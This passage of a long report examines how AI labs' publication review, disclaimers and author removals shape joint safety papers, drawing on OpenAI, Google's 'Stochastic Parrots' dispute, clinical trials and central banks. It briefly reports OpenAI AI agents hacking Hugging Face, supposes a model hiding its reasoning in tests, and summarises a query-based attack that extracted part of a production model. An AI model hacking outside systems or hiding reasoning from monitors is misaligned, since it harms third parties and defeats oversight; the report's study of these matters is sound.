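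An OpenAI spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, denied that the company suppressed research and said its economic work had expanded since it hired its first chief economist. That expansion is compatible with Cunningham's complaint, because a team can grow while its employer becomes more selective about what it publishes. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that he did not object to discussing hard subjects, but that because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Kwon's message explains the complaint more than it rebuts it, because on his view OpenAI can't publish a gloomy forecast of job losses and leave the remedy to others, as a university economist can.

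A former OpenAI policy researcher gives a similar account in *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why labs keep safety work to themselves. The researcher said that approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for anyone "publishing a problem without also publishing a solution". Two researchers at Anthropic said that staff there were largely free to publish safety work but had to weigh its usefulness against the effort. One of those conversations took place in late 2023. All these sources are anonymous, and the essay's author thinks that ordinary causes such as lack of time probably explain most unpublished safety research.

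Brundage, Cunningham and the anonymous researchers were mostly discussing work inside a single company. The restriction is likely to be tighter for a cross-lab paper, because the subject has to be acceptable at every lab whose staff take part. Job losses might be an acceptable subject at Anthropic, whose chief executive often talks about them, but an awkward one at OpenAI. Chain-of-thought monitoring was an unusually convenient subject in 2025, because all the labs had reasoning models, the paper did not rank them, and it came with a research programme that the labs could say they were already pursuing.

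### Silence before review

People who censor themselves seldom say so, and those who report no pressure may not be typical. The essay on closed-door research quotes Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who had met no resistance to his work on extreme risks, as writing that he cares less than most about pushback. For that reason, he wrote, the average person at the company might not report the same experience if they tried to do his work.

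Colleagues probably care more about what happens to people after they publish than about any written rule. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, co-wrote a report for a Georgetown University research centre that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Fortune (2024) recalled that Sam Altman was angry with her for it. Toner was not an employee and did not need the company's approval to publish, but an employee who heard the story could easily conclude that they should worry about how the company's leaders will react to a paper as well as whether it will be approved.

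Korbak and Balesni, who started *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, both later joined OpenAI, which fired them and a colleague, Jasmine Wang, in October 2026. The three gave their side of the dispute in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Balesni had been organising work across companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. By their account, he did this with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. The three wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, everyone at the company was "left guessing where the line is".

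OpenAI disputes this. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also described repeated violations, some unrelated to the outside evaluators, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns.

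Outsiders can't tell who is right about the firings, but the effect on future papers depends less on that than on what the remaining staff believe. Organising a cross-lab paper means talking to competitors for weeks before there is a draft to approve. If the rules for those conversations are unclear, a cautious person will say less than the rules allow, or won't start. So far, the evidence that this is happening comes from the three people who lost their jobs. Nobody has published a survey of those who stayed.

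### Whether weak wording shows employer pressure

Readers sometimes conclude that an employer toned down a joint paper when it sounds much less worried about AI than they know one of its authors to be. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) got this reaction. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as academics and policy researchers. One critic complained that the paper suggested licensing only half-heartedly, and that its authors were clearly more worried than the text reflected.

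Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the lead authors, replied that he thought the world needed "the more intense versions of what's proposed in the paper". The critic was therefore right that the text was milder than the views of at least one main author, but Anderljung gave a different reason for it. He said that writing with many co-authors on a contentious subject is difficult and "will often lead to recommendations being weaker than they otherwise would be". He thought a broad coalition was worth that compromise. Another author said that the group had been looking for points of agreement, not for ambitious new policies.

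Anderljung's remark is one person's impression, and someone who hoped to work with the labs again would be unlikely to volunteer that one of them had demanded changes. It is also hard to tell compromise from employer pressure. When a co-author from a lab asks for a softer verb, the others may not know whether that is the co-author's own opinion or a guess about what the lawyers will say. Even without employers, a group of 24 people would probably have produced something weaker than Anderljung wanted.

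Uncertainty also softens wording. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that chains of thought might become harder to monitor, and "might" was accurate because nobody knew how the next generation of models would reason.

Weak wording is therefore poor evidence of employer pressure. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that an employer softened a paper. Suppose also that 90 percent of softened papers have weak wording, and that 70 percent of the rest do too, because of compromise and honest doubt. Weak wording should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 56 percent. The increase will be small whenever weak wording is also common in papers that no employer softened.

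It helps more to look at where a paper's wording is weak. Scientific doubt should appear wherever the evidence is thin, while an employer's lawyers and publicists care mostly about sentences that mention its products, legal position or duties, as the Google cases suggest. If a paper is bold about the science and vague only about what companies must do, some kind of pressure is more likely, though it may have come from the lab's own researchers rather than a reviewer.

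Another approach is to compare papers that went through similar reviews. Two months before *Frontier AI Regulation*, a group with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which argued that developers should test their models for dangerous abilities. Anderljung co-wrote both papers. The critic who found the regulation paper timid had praised the earlier one without reservation, so review at those labs evidently did not make every text timid. The comparison is rough, because a company's policy staff would look harder at a paper that asks governments to pass laws than at one that mainly tells developers how to test models. Still, it is not clear that OpenAI objected to licensing, which its chief executive had recommended to the US Senate that May.

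### Joint papers that labs might have preferred not to see

Cross-lab papers sometimes contain bad news for the companies involved. Examples include *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, even without its legal passage, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), whose authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities. They sent ordinary queries to OpenAI's public service and recovered one complete layer of two of its smaller models for less than $20. They also worked out the internal width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, a number OpenAI had kept secret.

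They did not print that number, and they explain in a note that OpenAI had asked them to leave it out. The omission did little harm to the paper, because they could still describe the attack and show that it worked. Few papers are this open about what a company asked for, though nothing technical would prevent others from adding such a note.

Both papers reported experiments. It is much harder to find a cross-lab paper in which lab employees demand something the labs have openly opposed. Employees have mostly made such demands in letters. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quoted the New York Times on the current and former staff behind the 2024 Right to Warn letter, who accused OpenAI of putting profits first and using "hardball tactics" to keep workers quiet. NPR reported that in July 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, more than a thousand employees of leading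 AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak, Wang and Balesni counted 394 signatories from OpenAI.

One reason for the difference could be that a letter is not a research paper and may never go through employers' publication review. A thousand signatories are also harder to punish than five authors. But the contrast doesn't prove that review filters out blunt demands. People who want to make one may choose a letter because it is short and reaches the newspapers, and by September some company executives were calling for a slowdown themselves.

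### Clinical trials and the right to delay

Medical researchers have much better figures on this problem. Drug companies pay hospitals and universities to run trials, and the contract or the trial protocol (the plan that an ethics committee approves) usually sets out who may publish the results. Because committees keep the protocols, researchers can compare them with the papers published later.

In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials*, Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) compared the protocols and published articles of 44 trials that Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols limited the investigators' right to publish. In 22, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these limits. Kasenda and colleagues (2016) studied 647 protocols for industry-sponsored trials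 in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those allowed the company to disapprove the manuscript or at least to review it first. Because the 393 include protocols that gave the company only a right to review, they don't show how many companies could have blocked a paper.

Some companies have vetoed publication. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper versions of a thyroid drug worked as well as the brand-name version, whose maker had paid for her study. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish. She withdrew the article in January 1995, shortly before it was due to appear in a leading medical journal, and it was not published until 1997.

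Many universities now refuse such terms. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005) surveyed the officials who negotiate trial contracts at American medical schools, and 107 of 122 responded. More than 85 percent said they would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether the results were published. They were less firm about other kinds of influence, and half would have let the sponsor write the first draft.

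The usual compromise is a clause that lets the sponsor delay publication but not veto it. The sponsor receives the manuscript, often 30 to 60 days before submission, and can ask the authors to remove confidential information. It may get more time to file a patent. After that, the authors can publish even if the sponsor dislikes the conclusions. If the four labs in the earlier example had only this right, the disputed claim would always stay in the paper, and the slowest lab could delay publication only as long as the contract allowed.

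A lab could offer its own safety researchers similar terms, but they have less bargaining power than a medical school because the lab can dismiss them. The school is a separate institution with its own lawyers and can turn down the contract. The comparison fits outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research better, since they negotiate with labs as separate organisations. Such a clause also does little about the choice of topics or self-censorship. A drug company decides which trials to pay for, and an investigator who wants the next contract has a reason to be tactful about the current one.

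Medicine's other advantage is that outsiders can find out which studies were never published. Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the US drug regulator's records of 74 antidepressant trials. The regulator had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published in articles that made the results look positive, and three were published as not positive. The researchers could not tell how much of this was due to sponsors and how much to authors or journals that preferred good news. They could count the missing trials because companies had to register them with the regulator before knowing the results. AI labs don't have to register their safety studies anywhere.

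## What a personal-capacity disclaimer does and does not say

Besides an employer disclaimer, a joint paper can carry an author disclaimer, a statement that being listed as an author doesn't mean agreeing with every claim. Suppose an OpenAI researcher co-writes a paper that recommends licensing AI developers. If the paper carries only an employer disclaimer, a reader can still conclude that the researcher favours licensing, but adding an author disclaimer makes that uncertain.

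### Six wordings

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways for AI developers to make claims that outsiders can check. Its 59 authors included staff of OpenAI and Google, but only the five primary authors endorsed the whole text. The licensing paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) has a sentence saying that, given the size of the group, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by the author's employer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which examines how governments could regulate AI through the chips it runs on, includes a very similar sentence.

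OpenAI was the only frontier lab with staff on that last paper, so it is not strictly a cross-lab paper. *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) is not one either, since its authors list no frontier lab affiliations, but it is a useful comparison because the two papers share several authors.

| Paper | On the authors | On their employers | Who believes a given sentence? |
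|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues (2020) | Authorship "does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report", except for the primary authors | No mention in the author note | The five primary authors |
| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Authorship "does not entail endorsement of all claims" | Nor does it entail "an endorsement on the part of any individual's organization" | Nobody in particular |
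| Sastry and colleagues (2024) | Authorship "does not imply agreement with every claim" | Nor is it "an endorsement from any author's respective organization" | Nobody in particular |
| Korbak and colleagues (2025) | The paper "represents the views of the individual authors" | It does "not necessarily" represent those of their institutions | All 41 authors, on a literal reading |
| Brundage and colleagues (2026) | Authorship "does not entail endorsement of all claims", except for the corresponding author | Nor does it imply "an endorsement on the part of any individual's organization" | Miles Brundage |
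| Casper and Mindermann (2026) | Written to "synthesise points of broad consensus" | Contributors are listed with their affiliations | Most contributors, but no named one |

The 2020 paper recommends that at least one AI lab estimate in great detail how much computing power a single project uses. A reader can infer that the five primary authors, including Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, believed this. A reader knows only that the other 54, including Jack Clark, then also at OpenAI, contributed something and agreed to be listed.

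The 2023 disclaimer makes no exception for the six authors who did the most to set the paper's direction, so a reader can't hold any named person to any particular sentence. Whoever wrote each sentence presumably believed it, but the reader doesn't know who that was.

Sastry and colleagues' main text is more helpful than their general disclaimer because it shows where they disagree. They describe twelve ways of using control over chips, from an international chip registry to physical limits on how chips connect, and then state that they "vary significantly in their views" about which ones are worth adopting, if any. A reader can therefore infer that they consider the twelve mechanisms worth discussing, but not that any particular author wants a chip registry.

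By contrast, Korbak and colleagues attributed their 2025 paper to its individual authors without reservation, so a reader may infer that Jakub Pachocki, Shane Legg and the other 39 all think developers should consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

Taken literally, that is a lot of agreement. Suppose each author privately agrees with any given sentence with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All 41 would then agree with it only 1.3 percent of the time. Real co-authors agree more often than that, since they chose to join the paper and could object to drafts. Still, if all 41 believe the whole text, they probably cut whatever any of them disliked. This would help explain why the main request to companies is to "consider" something. Alternatively, the authors may have meant only that the paper as a whole was theirs. In that case, its main recommendations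 are better evidence of what Pachocki thinks than a remark in its list of research questions.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to read too much into an author disclaimer. The 2023 paper has 24 authors. If each agrees with nine sentences out of ten, all 24 support a given sentence only 8 percent of the time, but any one named author still probably believes it. The phrase "not all claims" also does not distinguish a co-author who dislikes a footnote from one who rejects licensing altogether.

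Some disclaimers cover only a paper's recommendations. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo with two authors from Google DeepMind, states that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. It makes no such reservation about its factual claims, so a reader can reasonably attribute those to all thirty authors.

Markus Anderljung co-authored all five papers that carry an author disclaimer, and Brundage co-authored four. The wording may therefore be a habit of one circle of policy researchers rather than a considered choice each time. Korbak and colleagues mostly came from technical research, where papers contain fewer recommendations to disagree about.

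The employer disclaimers have less variety, and it is easy to overestimate them. "Not necessarily" leaves open whether the company agrees. OpenAI might accept every word of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and the note would still be accurate. It is also the authors who make this statement, so a reader learns nothing from it about what the company itself thinks of the paper. (Whether it has any legal force is a separate matter.)

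### When the author runs the research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI systems able to do AI research could compress years of progress into months. It recommends that policymakers consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Its 22 authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark and Anton Korinek of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

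Clark co-wrote both this paper and an Anthropic report that it cites for the share of the company's code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues introduce that figure with "Anthropic reports that". The reader is supposed to understand that Clark speaks for the company in the report and for himself in the paper. This is reasonable, since Anthropic published the report and twenty people from elsewhere helped write the paper, but few readers would notice the change in role.

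An author's listed affiliation can also change between documents. Dawn Song signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of AI companies, as a vice president for AI research at Meta. Two months later, the intelligence explosion paper listed her only under the University of California, Berkeley. She may have left Meta, or she may have preferred to write as a professor. If she was still at Meta, listing only Berkeley kept the company's name off the paper more effectively than a disclaimer would have.

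Journalists tend to identify authors by their job titles. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, introduced Pachocki as OpenAI's chief scientist and Clark as an Anthropic co-founder. Her story was mostly about Alan Chan, the lead author, who had told reporters the day after publication that the labs could not be trusted completely to tell the public how safe their models were. Chan works at GovAI, a think tank, and was giving his own opinion. Someone who reads only that he wrote a paper with the labs' top researchers might think those researchers had joined in his criticism.

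Even a person writing alone can be taken to speak for an industry. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that the idea of racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously, and Axios quoted him in a story titled *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

A personal-capacity disclaimer makes the most sense when someone's opinion isn't closely tied to the decisions they make at work. If a junior researcher at OpenAI thinks the company should stop training models in a certain way, they have to persuade several people before anything happens. Pachocki directs the research. He can't commit the company to everything he believes, because other executives control budgets and product launches, but on a technical question "OpenAI's view" may be mostly his own. The disclaimer is accurate for both of them, but in Pachocki's case it may mean only that the company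 hasn't written his opinion down as policy.

A chief executive's personal view is the hardest to separate from the company's. Dario Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes itself as a statement from employees, with his title as chief executive of Anthropic. The organisers attached a personal-capacity disclaimer to the comments that some signatories wrote, but not to the statement itself. When the head of a company asks the US government to support an international effort, an official would probably conclude that the company is in favour, even without a board vote, which most companies never hold on a question like this.

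### Paid time and company data

Safety researchers at a lab usually write about safety as part of their job, on company computers during the working week. "Personal capacity" can suggest that someone wrote a paper at home without using anything from the office, but that isn't true of most cross-lab papers. In the 2025 paper, the note stating that the views are personal also includes a British government contact address for Korbak.

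Korbak and colleagues don't use the phrase "personal capacity". Their note describes whose views the paper contains, and people can form their own views during paid hours, as professors often do. The note would be misleading only if readers took it to mean that the employers had contributed nothing.

A personal-capacity disclaimer is harder to apply to company data. For example, an Anthropic researcher might write in a joint paper that one of the company's unreleased models hid its reasoning in a fifth of tests. The statement matters to readers because the author works at Anthropic and could see results that nobody outside the company could have obtained. The author can call any recommendation based on the finding a personal opinion, but the finding itself is a factual claim based on Anthropic's data.

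Chan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by taking their figures from published company documents. They cite Anthropic for the share of research work that its AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Readers with questions about this number can ask Anthropic. The opinion that such figures justify new reporting requirements is the authors' own.

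### Altman's complaint about Helen Toner

The row over Helen Toner's October 2023 report shows how a company reacts when an author's blurred role harms it, though the report was not a cross-lab paper. Toner, then on OpenAI's board, wrote *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. *Decoding Intentions* examines how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise about AI. It contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude and so, the three wrote, avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off.

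That November, the New York Times reported that Sam Altman had reprimanded Toner and told colleagues by email that the report was dangerous to the company, which the Federal Trade Commission was then investigating. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the report as an academic paper. According to the New Yorker, she later apologised to the board for not anticipating how people might perceive it.

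Toner was right about her role, since Georgetown employed her to do this kind of research and OpenAI had not asked her to speak for it. But Altman was talking about how readers would react, and he was probably right that a regulator or reporter would pay more attention to criticism of OpenAI from one of its directors than from another academic. A disclaimer could not have changed that, because readers would still have known that she was on OpenAI's board.

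However, his argument is inconvenient for companies that rely on employer disclaimers, because if a director's criticism carries weight despite her separate role, a chief scientist's recommendation should too. A company could consistently reply that weight and authority are different, and that Toner's words damaged OpenAI without committing it to anything. But it couldn't then dismiss a paper signed by its own research leaders as private opinion.

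Her position also differed from an employee's. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had a duty to its mission of making sure that AI benefits humanity, and they were supposed to supervise Altman. One could argue that public criticism was part of that duty, or that a director should have raised the criticism with the board first. An employee who co-writes a safety paper has no supervisory role that could justify such criticism.

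### Can a reviewed paper be personal?

A sceptic might argue that once an employer has reviewed a paper, the authors can no longer call it personal:

1. The employer read the draft and could have kept its employees' names off it.
2. An employer that could have kept its employees' names off a text, and lets them appear, accepts what the text says.
3. If a company accepts what a text says, the text expresses the company's views.
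4. Therefore a reviewed paper expresses the company's views, whatever its disclaimer says.

Premise 1 is usually true, though the employer may have only skimmed the draft for secrets. The argument fails because it uses "accepts" in two senses. In premise 2 the word can only mean that the company tolerates the text, but in premise 3 it has to mean that the company agrees with it. Newspaper editors regularly accept guest columns without agreeing with them, and readers don't take those columns as the newspaper's opinion.

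An employer can permit publication without agreeing with a paper, so a disclaimer on a reviewed paper can be honest. But this reasoning only covers reviewers who approve or reject a paper without changing it. In 2020, a Google manager went further and asked for a "positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems. If authors change a sentence because their employer wants it changed, the new sentence reflects the company's preference, and the authors may not believe it. The employer has then helped write the paper, and a note attributing everything to the authors would be inaccurate for that sentence.

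In most cases the effect is probably less dramatic. A reviewer objects to a strong sentence, and the authors replace it with a weaker one that they also believe. Someone who thinks companies must preserve readable reasoning also thinks they should consider doing so. Every sentence in the published paper may then reflect what its authors believe, although the paper as a whole makes them look less worried than they are.

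"Personal" can mean that the authors believe what they wrote, or that they alone decided what to write. Authors can still believe what they wrote after an employer review, but they no longer have sole control over it. An employer disclaimer normally concerns belief, and information about who controlled the content is currently seldom available elsewhere.

### Rules in government and central banks

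Public institutions have dealt with this problem for much longer. US federal ethics rules restrict how executive branch employees may use their official titles when they write in their own time. In general, they may give the title only as one of several biographical details, with no more prominence than the others. An article in a scientific or professional journal may give the title if it carries a "reasonably prominent" disclaimer that the agency finds satisfactory.

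Under a separate rule, outsiders may not pay a government employee for writing that relates to the employee's duties. Writing counts as related if, among other things, it draws substantially on nonpublic information, deals in significant part with the employee's assignments over the past year, or concerns an ongoing policy of the agency. Most lab authors' papers would count, because they write about what they work on. But the rule only bars outside payment. The government doesn't conclude that the employee must be speaking for the agency, which suggests that closeness to the job is a weak reason to doubt that the views are personal.

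The standard disclaimer at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, goes further by stating that the Commission "disclaims responsibility for any private publication or statement of any SEC employee or Commissioner". The speaker then adds that the views are not necessarily those of the Commission, the other commissioners or the staff. Commissioners and junior lawyers both use it, so seniority alone doesn't mean that someone speaks for the institution.

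The disclaimer works for the SEC because the agency states its official positions separately. Its commissioners, up to five of them, adopt rules by majority vote and publish them. If a commissioner says in a speech that a rule is too strict, anyone can look up the rule. AI companies publish policies and system cards, but on many research questions they have no official position to compare with an employee's paper. OpenAI's chief scientist may have recommended preserving readable chains of thought before anyone at OpenAI had needed to decide whether the company agreed.

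Central bank working papers are the closest match to papers by lab employees. The authors are staff economists who write during paid hours, often with confidential data and under their managers' supervision, and the bank publishes the papers on its website. The Federal Reserve Board's standard note states that the conclusions "do not indicate concurrence by other members of the research staff". The Bank of England also instructs the press not to report a paper as representing the views of the Bank or its policy committees. Financial journalists mostly understand the convention, partly because the banks announce their actual decisions on fixed dates.

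The disclaimer does not make the research independent, though. In *Fifty Shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková, Kempf and Pástor (2021) compared central bank and academic research on quantitative easing, the policy of buying bonds with newly created money. The central bank papers reported larger effects on output and inflation, and their abstracts used more positive language. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output also went on to have better careers at their banks. The banks' economists may report larger effects because they understand the policy better, but Fabo and colleagues also surveyed central banks and found that management was substantially involved in producing research. A reader can believe a disclaimer that a paper is not official policy and still expect its conclusions to suit the employer.

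AI companies could copy parts of the SEC's approach with little effort. Most usefully, a company could issue the disclaimer itself, as the SEC does, and say where to find its policy on the subject, or that it has none.

### Clearer statements

Authors could also explain what the review covered. A note for a paper with staff from three labs might read: "Employees of companies A, B and C submitted this draft to their employers. A and B checked it for confidential information. C also read it for legal risk and asked for two changes to section 4, which we made. We did not ask any company whether it agrees." These four lines would give readers most of the information they now have to guess. A similar note would have made the review of Google's recommendation paper much harder to hide.

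Companies may refuse to let authors publish such details, since a request for changes can look bad even when it has a good reason. They would more readily approve a shorter version that lists only the purposes of the review. There is also a precedent for reporting a specific request. In 2024, the researchers who extracted part of an OpenAI model explained that they had left out a number because the company asked them to.

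Another improvement would be to record which authors agree with each claim. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) makes a similar philosophical case about scholars who use AI to help write papers. It says contributors should be able to understand, justify and defend the particular claims they shaped, and draws on Levy's (2025) argument that in highly collaborative science, often nobody can answer for a whole paper. If that is right, an author list cannot show who stands behind each claim.

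Many journals already print contribution statements, which record who designed the study, did the analysis or wrote the text. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) reports what researchers in two computing fields think of them. One participant hoped they would "reduce the author bloating", meaning the listing of people who had done very little. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists 36 authors alphabetically, and a contribution statement would help show what each of them did. It wouldn't show whether they agreed with the paper, because someone can draft a fair summary of a proposal and still think the proposal is a mistake.

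Medical consensus panels come closer to what is needed, because their members often vote on each recommendation and the published paper gives the percentage in favour. A cross-lab paper could do the same for its ten or so most important claims. With 41 authors, that makes about 410 answers, which would fit in an appendix. Authors should be able to choose "no position", because many will know a lot about one section and little about the rest.

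Readers would learn the most from named answers, but each employer would then have a list of specific statements to object to. Totals would protect individuals better. The paper could report, for example, that 20 of the 23 frontier-lab employees and all 18 other authors supported a claim. It could not break the figures down by company, because Meta had only one author and a figure for Meta would reveal that person's answer.

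Signed reservations are the simplest option for those who disagree. In *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, about 100 of the 1,386 signatories added comments in their own names. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the problem was real but that the remedy would work only internationally, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded from the comments that signing did not mean agreement. More than nine in ten signatories left no comment, but that does not mean they all agreed with every word.

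A joint paper could print such comments in an appendix, as courts print dissenting opinions. Unlike a judge's dissent, though, a lab employee's comment would presumably need approval through the same review as the rest of the paper. An employer would more readily approve a comment saying the paper asks too much of companies than one saying it asks too little. If most of the published comments from lab employees said it asks too much, readers would have to wonder which other comments the employers had rejected.

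## Withdrawn, anonymous and missing authors

Disclaimers cover only the people on the author list, and others may have helped write a joint paper without being listed. Most absences have ordinary causes, but when a well-known researcher is missing, readers often suspect that the employer was responsible, and they are sometimes right. The paper seldom contains enough information to show why someone is missing.

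### Seven kinds of absence

Many medical journals use the definition of authorship from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* says an author must contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data, draft the text or review it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Everyone who meets all four conditions should be an author, and those who meet only some should be acknowledged instead.

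These rules don't bind AI conferences or preprint servers, but they help to sort out the ways in which a contributor can be missing.

| Kind of absence | ICMJE conditions the person meets | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Never invited | None | Nothing |
| Declined an invitation | None, or some early advice | Nothing |
| Withdrew by choice | Usually contribution and drafting, but not final approval or accountability | Nothing, unless someone talks |
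| Removed on an employer's instruction | Contribution and drafting, and perhaps a wish to meet the other two | Nothing, unless the remaining authors add a note |
| Anonymous | Possibly the first three, but outsiders can't hold the person accountable | That an unnamed person took part |
| Under a pseudonym | The same as for an anonymous author | A name, which some readers may recognise |
| Moved to the acknowledgements | Anything from one to all four | The name, but not what the person did |

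The rules work well for someone who withdraws because they no longer believe the conclusions. That person did some of the work but won't answer for the result, so an acknowledgement is about right. Readers may take an acknowledgement as a sign of support, so ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone the authors thank.

The authorship rules are poorly suited to cases where an employer orders an author's removal. The researcher has done the work and may be willing to defend it, but the employer won't let them do so in public. ICMJE forbids authors to exclude a colleague by denying them the chance to review the draft or approve the final version, but that rule is meant for co-authors who want to keep the credit to themselves, and it doesn't mention employers. If the authors can't agree on who qualifies, ICMJE says the institution where the work took place should investigate,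 which for a lab researcher is the company that ordered the removal.

### How "Stochastic Parrots" lost its Google names

The best-documented removal happened at Google in 2020. The paper's authors all worked at Google or the University of Washington, so it was not a cross-lab paper. But Google, like a lab reviewing a joint paper, was reviewing work by some authors it did not employ.

In September 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and they decided to write about it together (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*). Bender brought in a doctoral student, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in four colleagues from her team: her co-lead Margaret Mitchell, Ben Hutchinson, Mark Díaz and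 Vinodkumar Prabhakaran. Five of the seven authors worked for Google.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender and Gebru, 2021) reviews known problems with large language models: the energy and money they consume, the biases in training data too large to document, the research effort they draw away from other approaches, and how easily people mistake fluent text for meaning. The paper includes no experiments. Google had recently started using such a model in its search engine. Mitchell thought the paper worthwhile but expected readers to find it boring.

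The authors submitted the draft to Google's internal review on 7 October and received approval a day later, according to Vice. They then sent it to a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and to more than 30 people for comments. Senior people at Google knew about the project, including Jeff Dean, the head of research, who had told Gebru that he would learn from reading the paper. She had also told the public relations and policy staff about it before the writing began. In an email that Platformer published, she complained that two months later they had done nothing except ask her for updates.

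In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of her Google colleagues by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia had a document listing the paper's faults, but she told Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, to read it to Gebru and not to send it. According to Gebru and her notes from the time, it contained no requests for specific edits. According to the document, the paper treated some topics "casually" and was too gloomy about the technology, and Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

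Gebru replied with six pages of explanations and asked how she could revise the paper. On 1 December she offered to take her name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she said, she would leave the company once her team could manage without her. Kacholia refused and ended Gebru's employment the next day, citing an angry email Gebru had sent to an internal list for women at Google's main AI lab.

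### The two accounts

Gebru and Google both say that her departure followed the request to withdraw the paper (Fortune, 2020), but they disagree about most of the rest.

Dean told staff that the authors had given one day's notice instead of two weeks and submitted the paper without waiting for the reviewers' comments. He said the reviewers then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". In his view, it discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored newer research on making them more efficient, and raised concerns about bias without covering recent work on reducing it. He wrote that the authors had received feedback explaining this and that Gebru had resigned.

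Gebru's colleagues replied in an open letter that managers had given no written feedback and had not let the authors revise the text or discuss the objections with whoever raised them. Bengio did pass on the objections, but only by reading them aloud, so the dispute is partly over what counts as feedback.

Dean was probably right that the draft was submitted late, but so were many others at Google, and reviewers had approved this one. His complaint about missing research is weaker. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found 128 references in the draft, including some to work on cutting the cost of language models and measuring their bias. The authors argued that these efforts had not gone far enough. Bender said she was very open to adding more references. The conference didn't need the final version until 22 January, eight weeks after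 Google's deadline, so there was plenty of time to add a few. Poor scholarship might have been a reason to ask for changes, but it doesn't explain an order to retract the paper.

Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper or why. One Google employee said that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others thought that rival responsible AI teams with closer ties to Google's products felt the authors had intruded on their area of work. Google explained the secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would spread the feedback around the company.

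It is also hard to settle whether Gebru resigned. She had said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, so the company had some basis for saying she resigned. But she had planned to choose a date later, and Kacholia wrote that her employment should end "faster than your email reflects".

### What the published paper reveals

The conference accepted the "stochastic parrots" paper on 22 December. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a talk about the paper and its history, Bender (2022) says that Google still would not let its employees appear as authors when the final version was due a month later. The published version lists Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", whose affiliation is "The Aether". Gebru could be listed because she no longer worked for Google.

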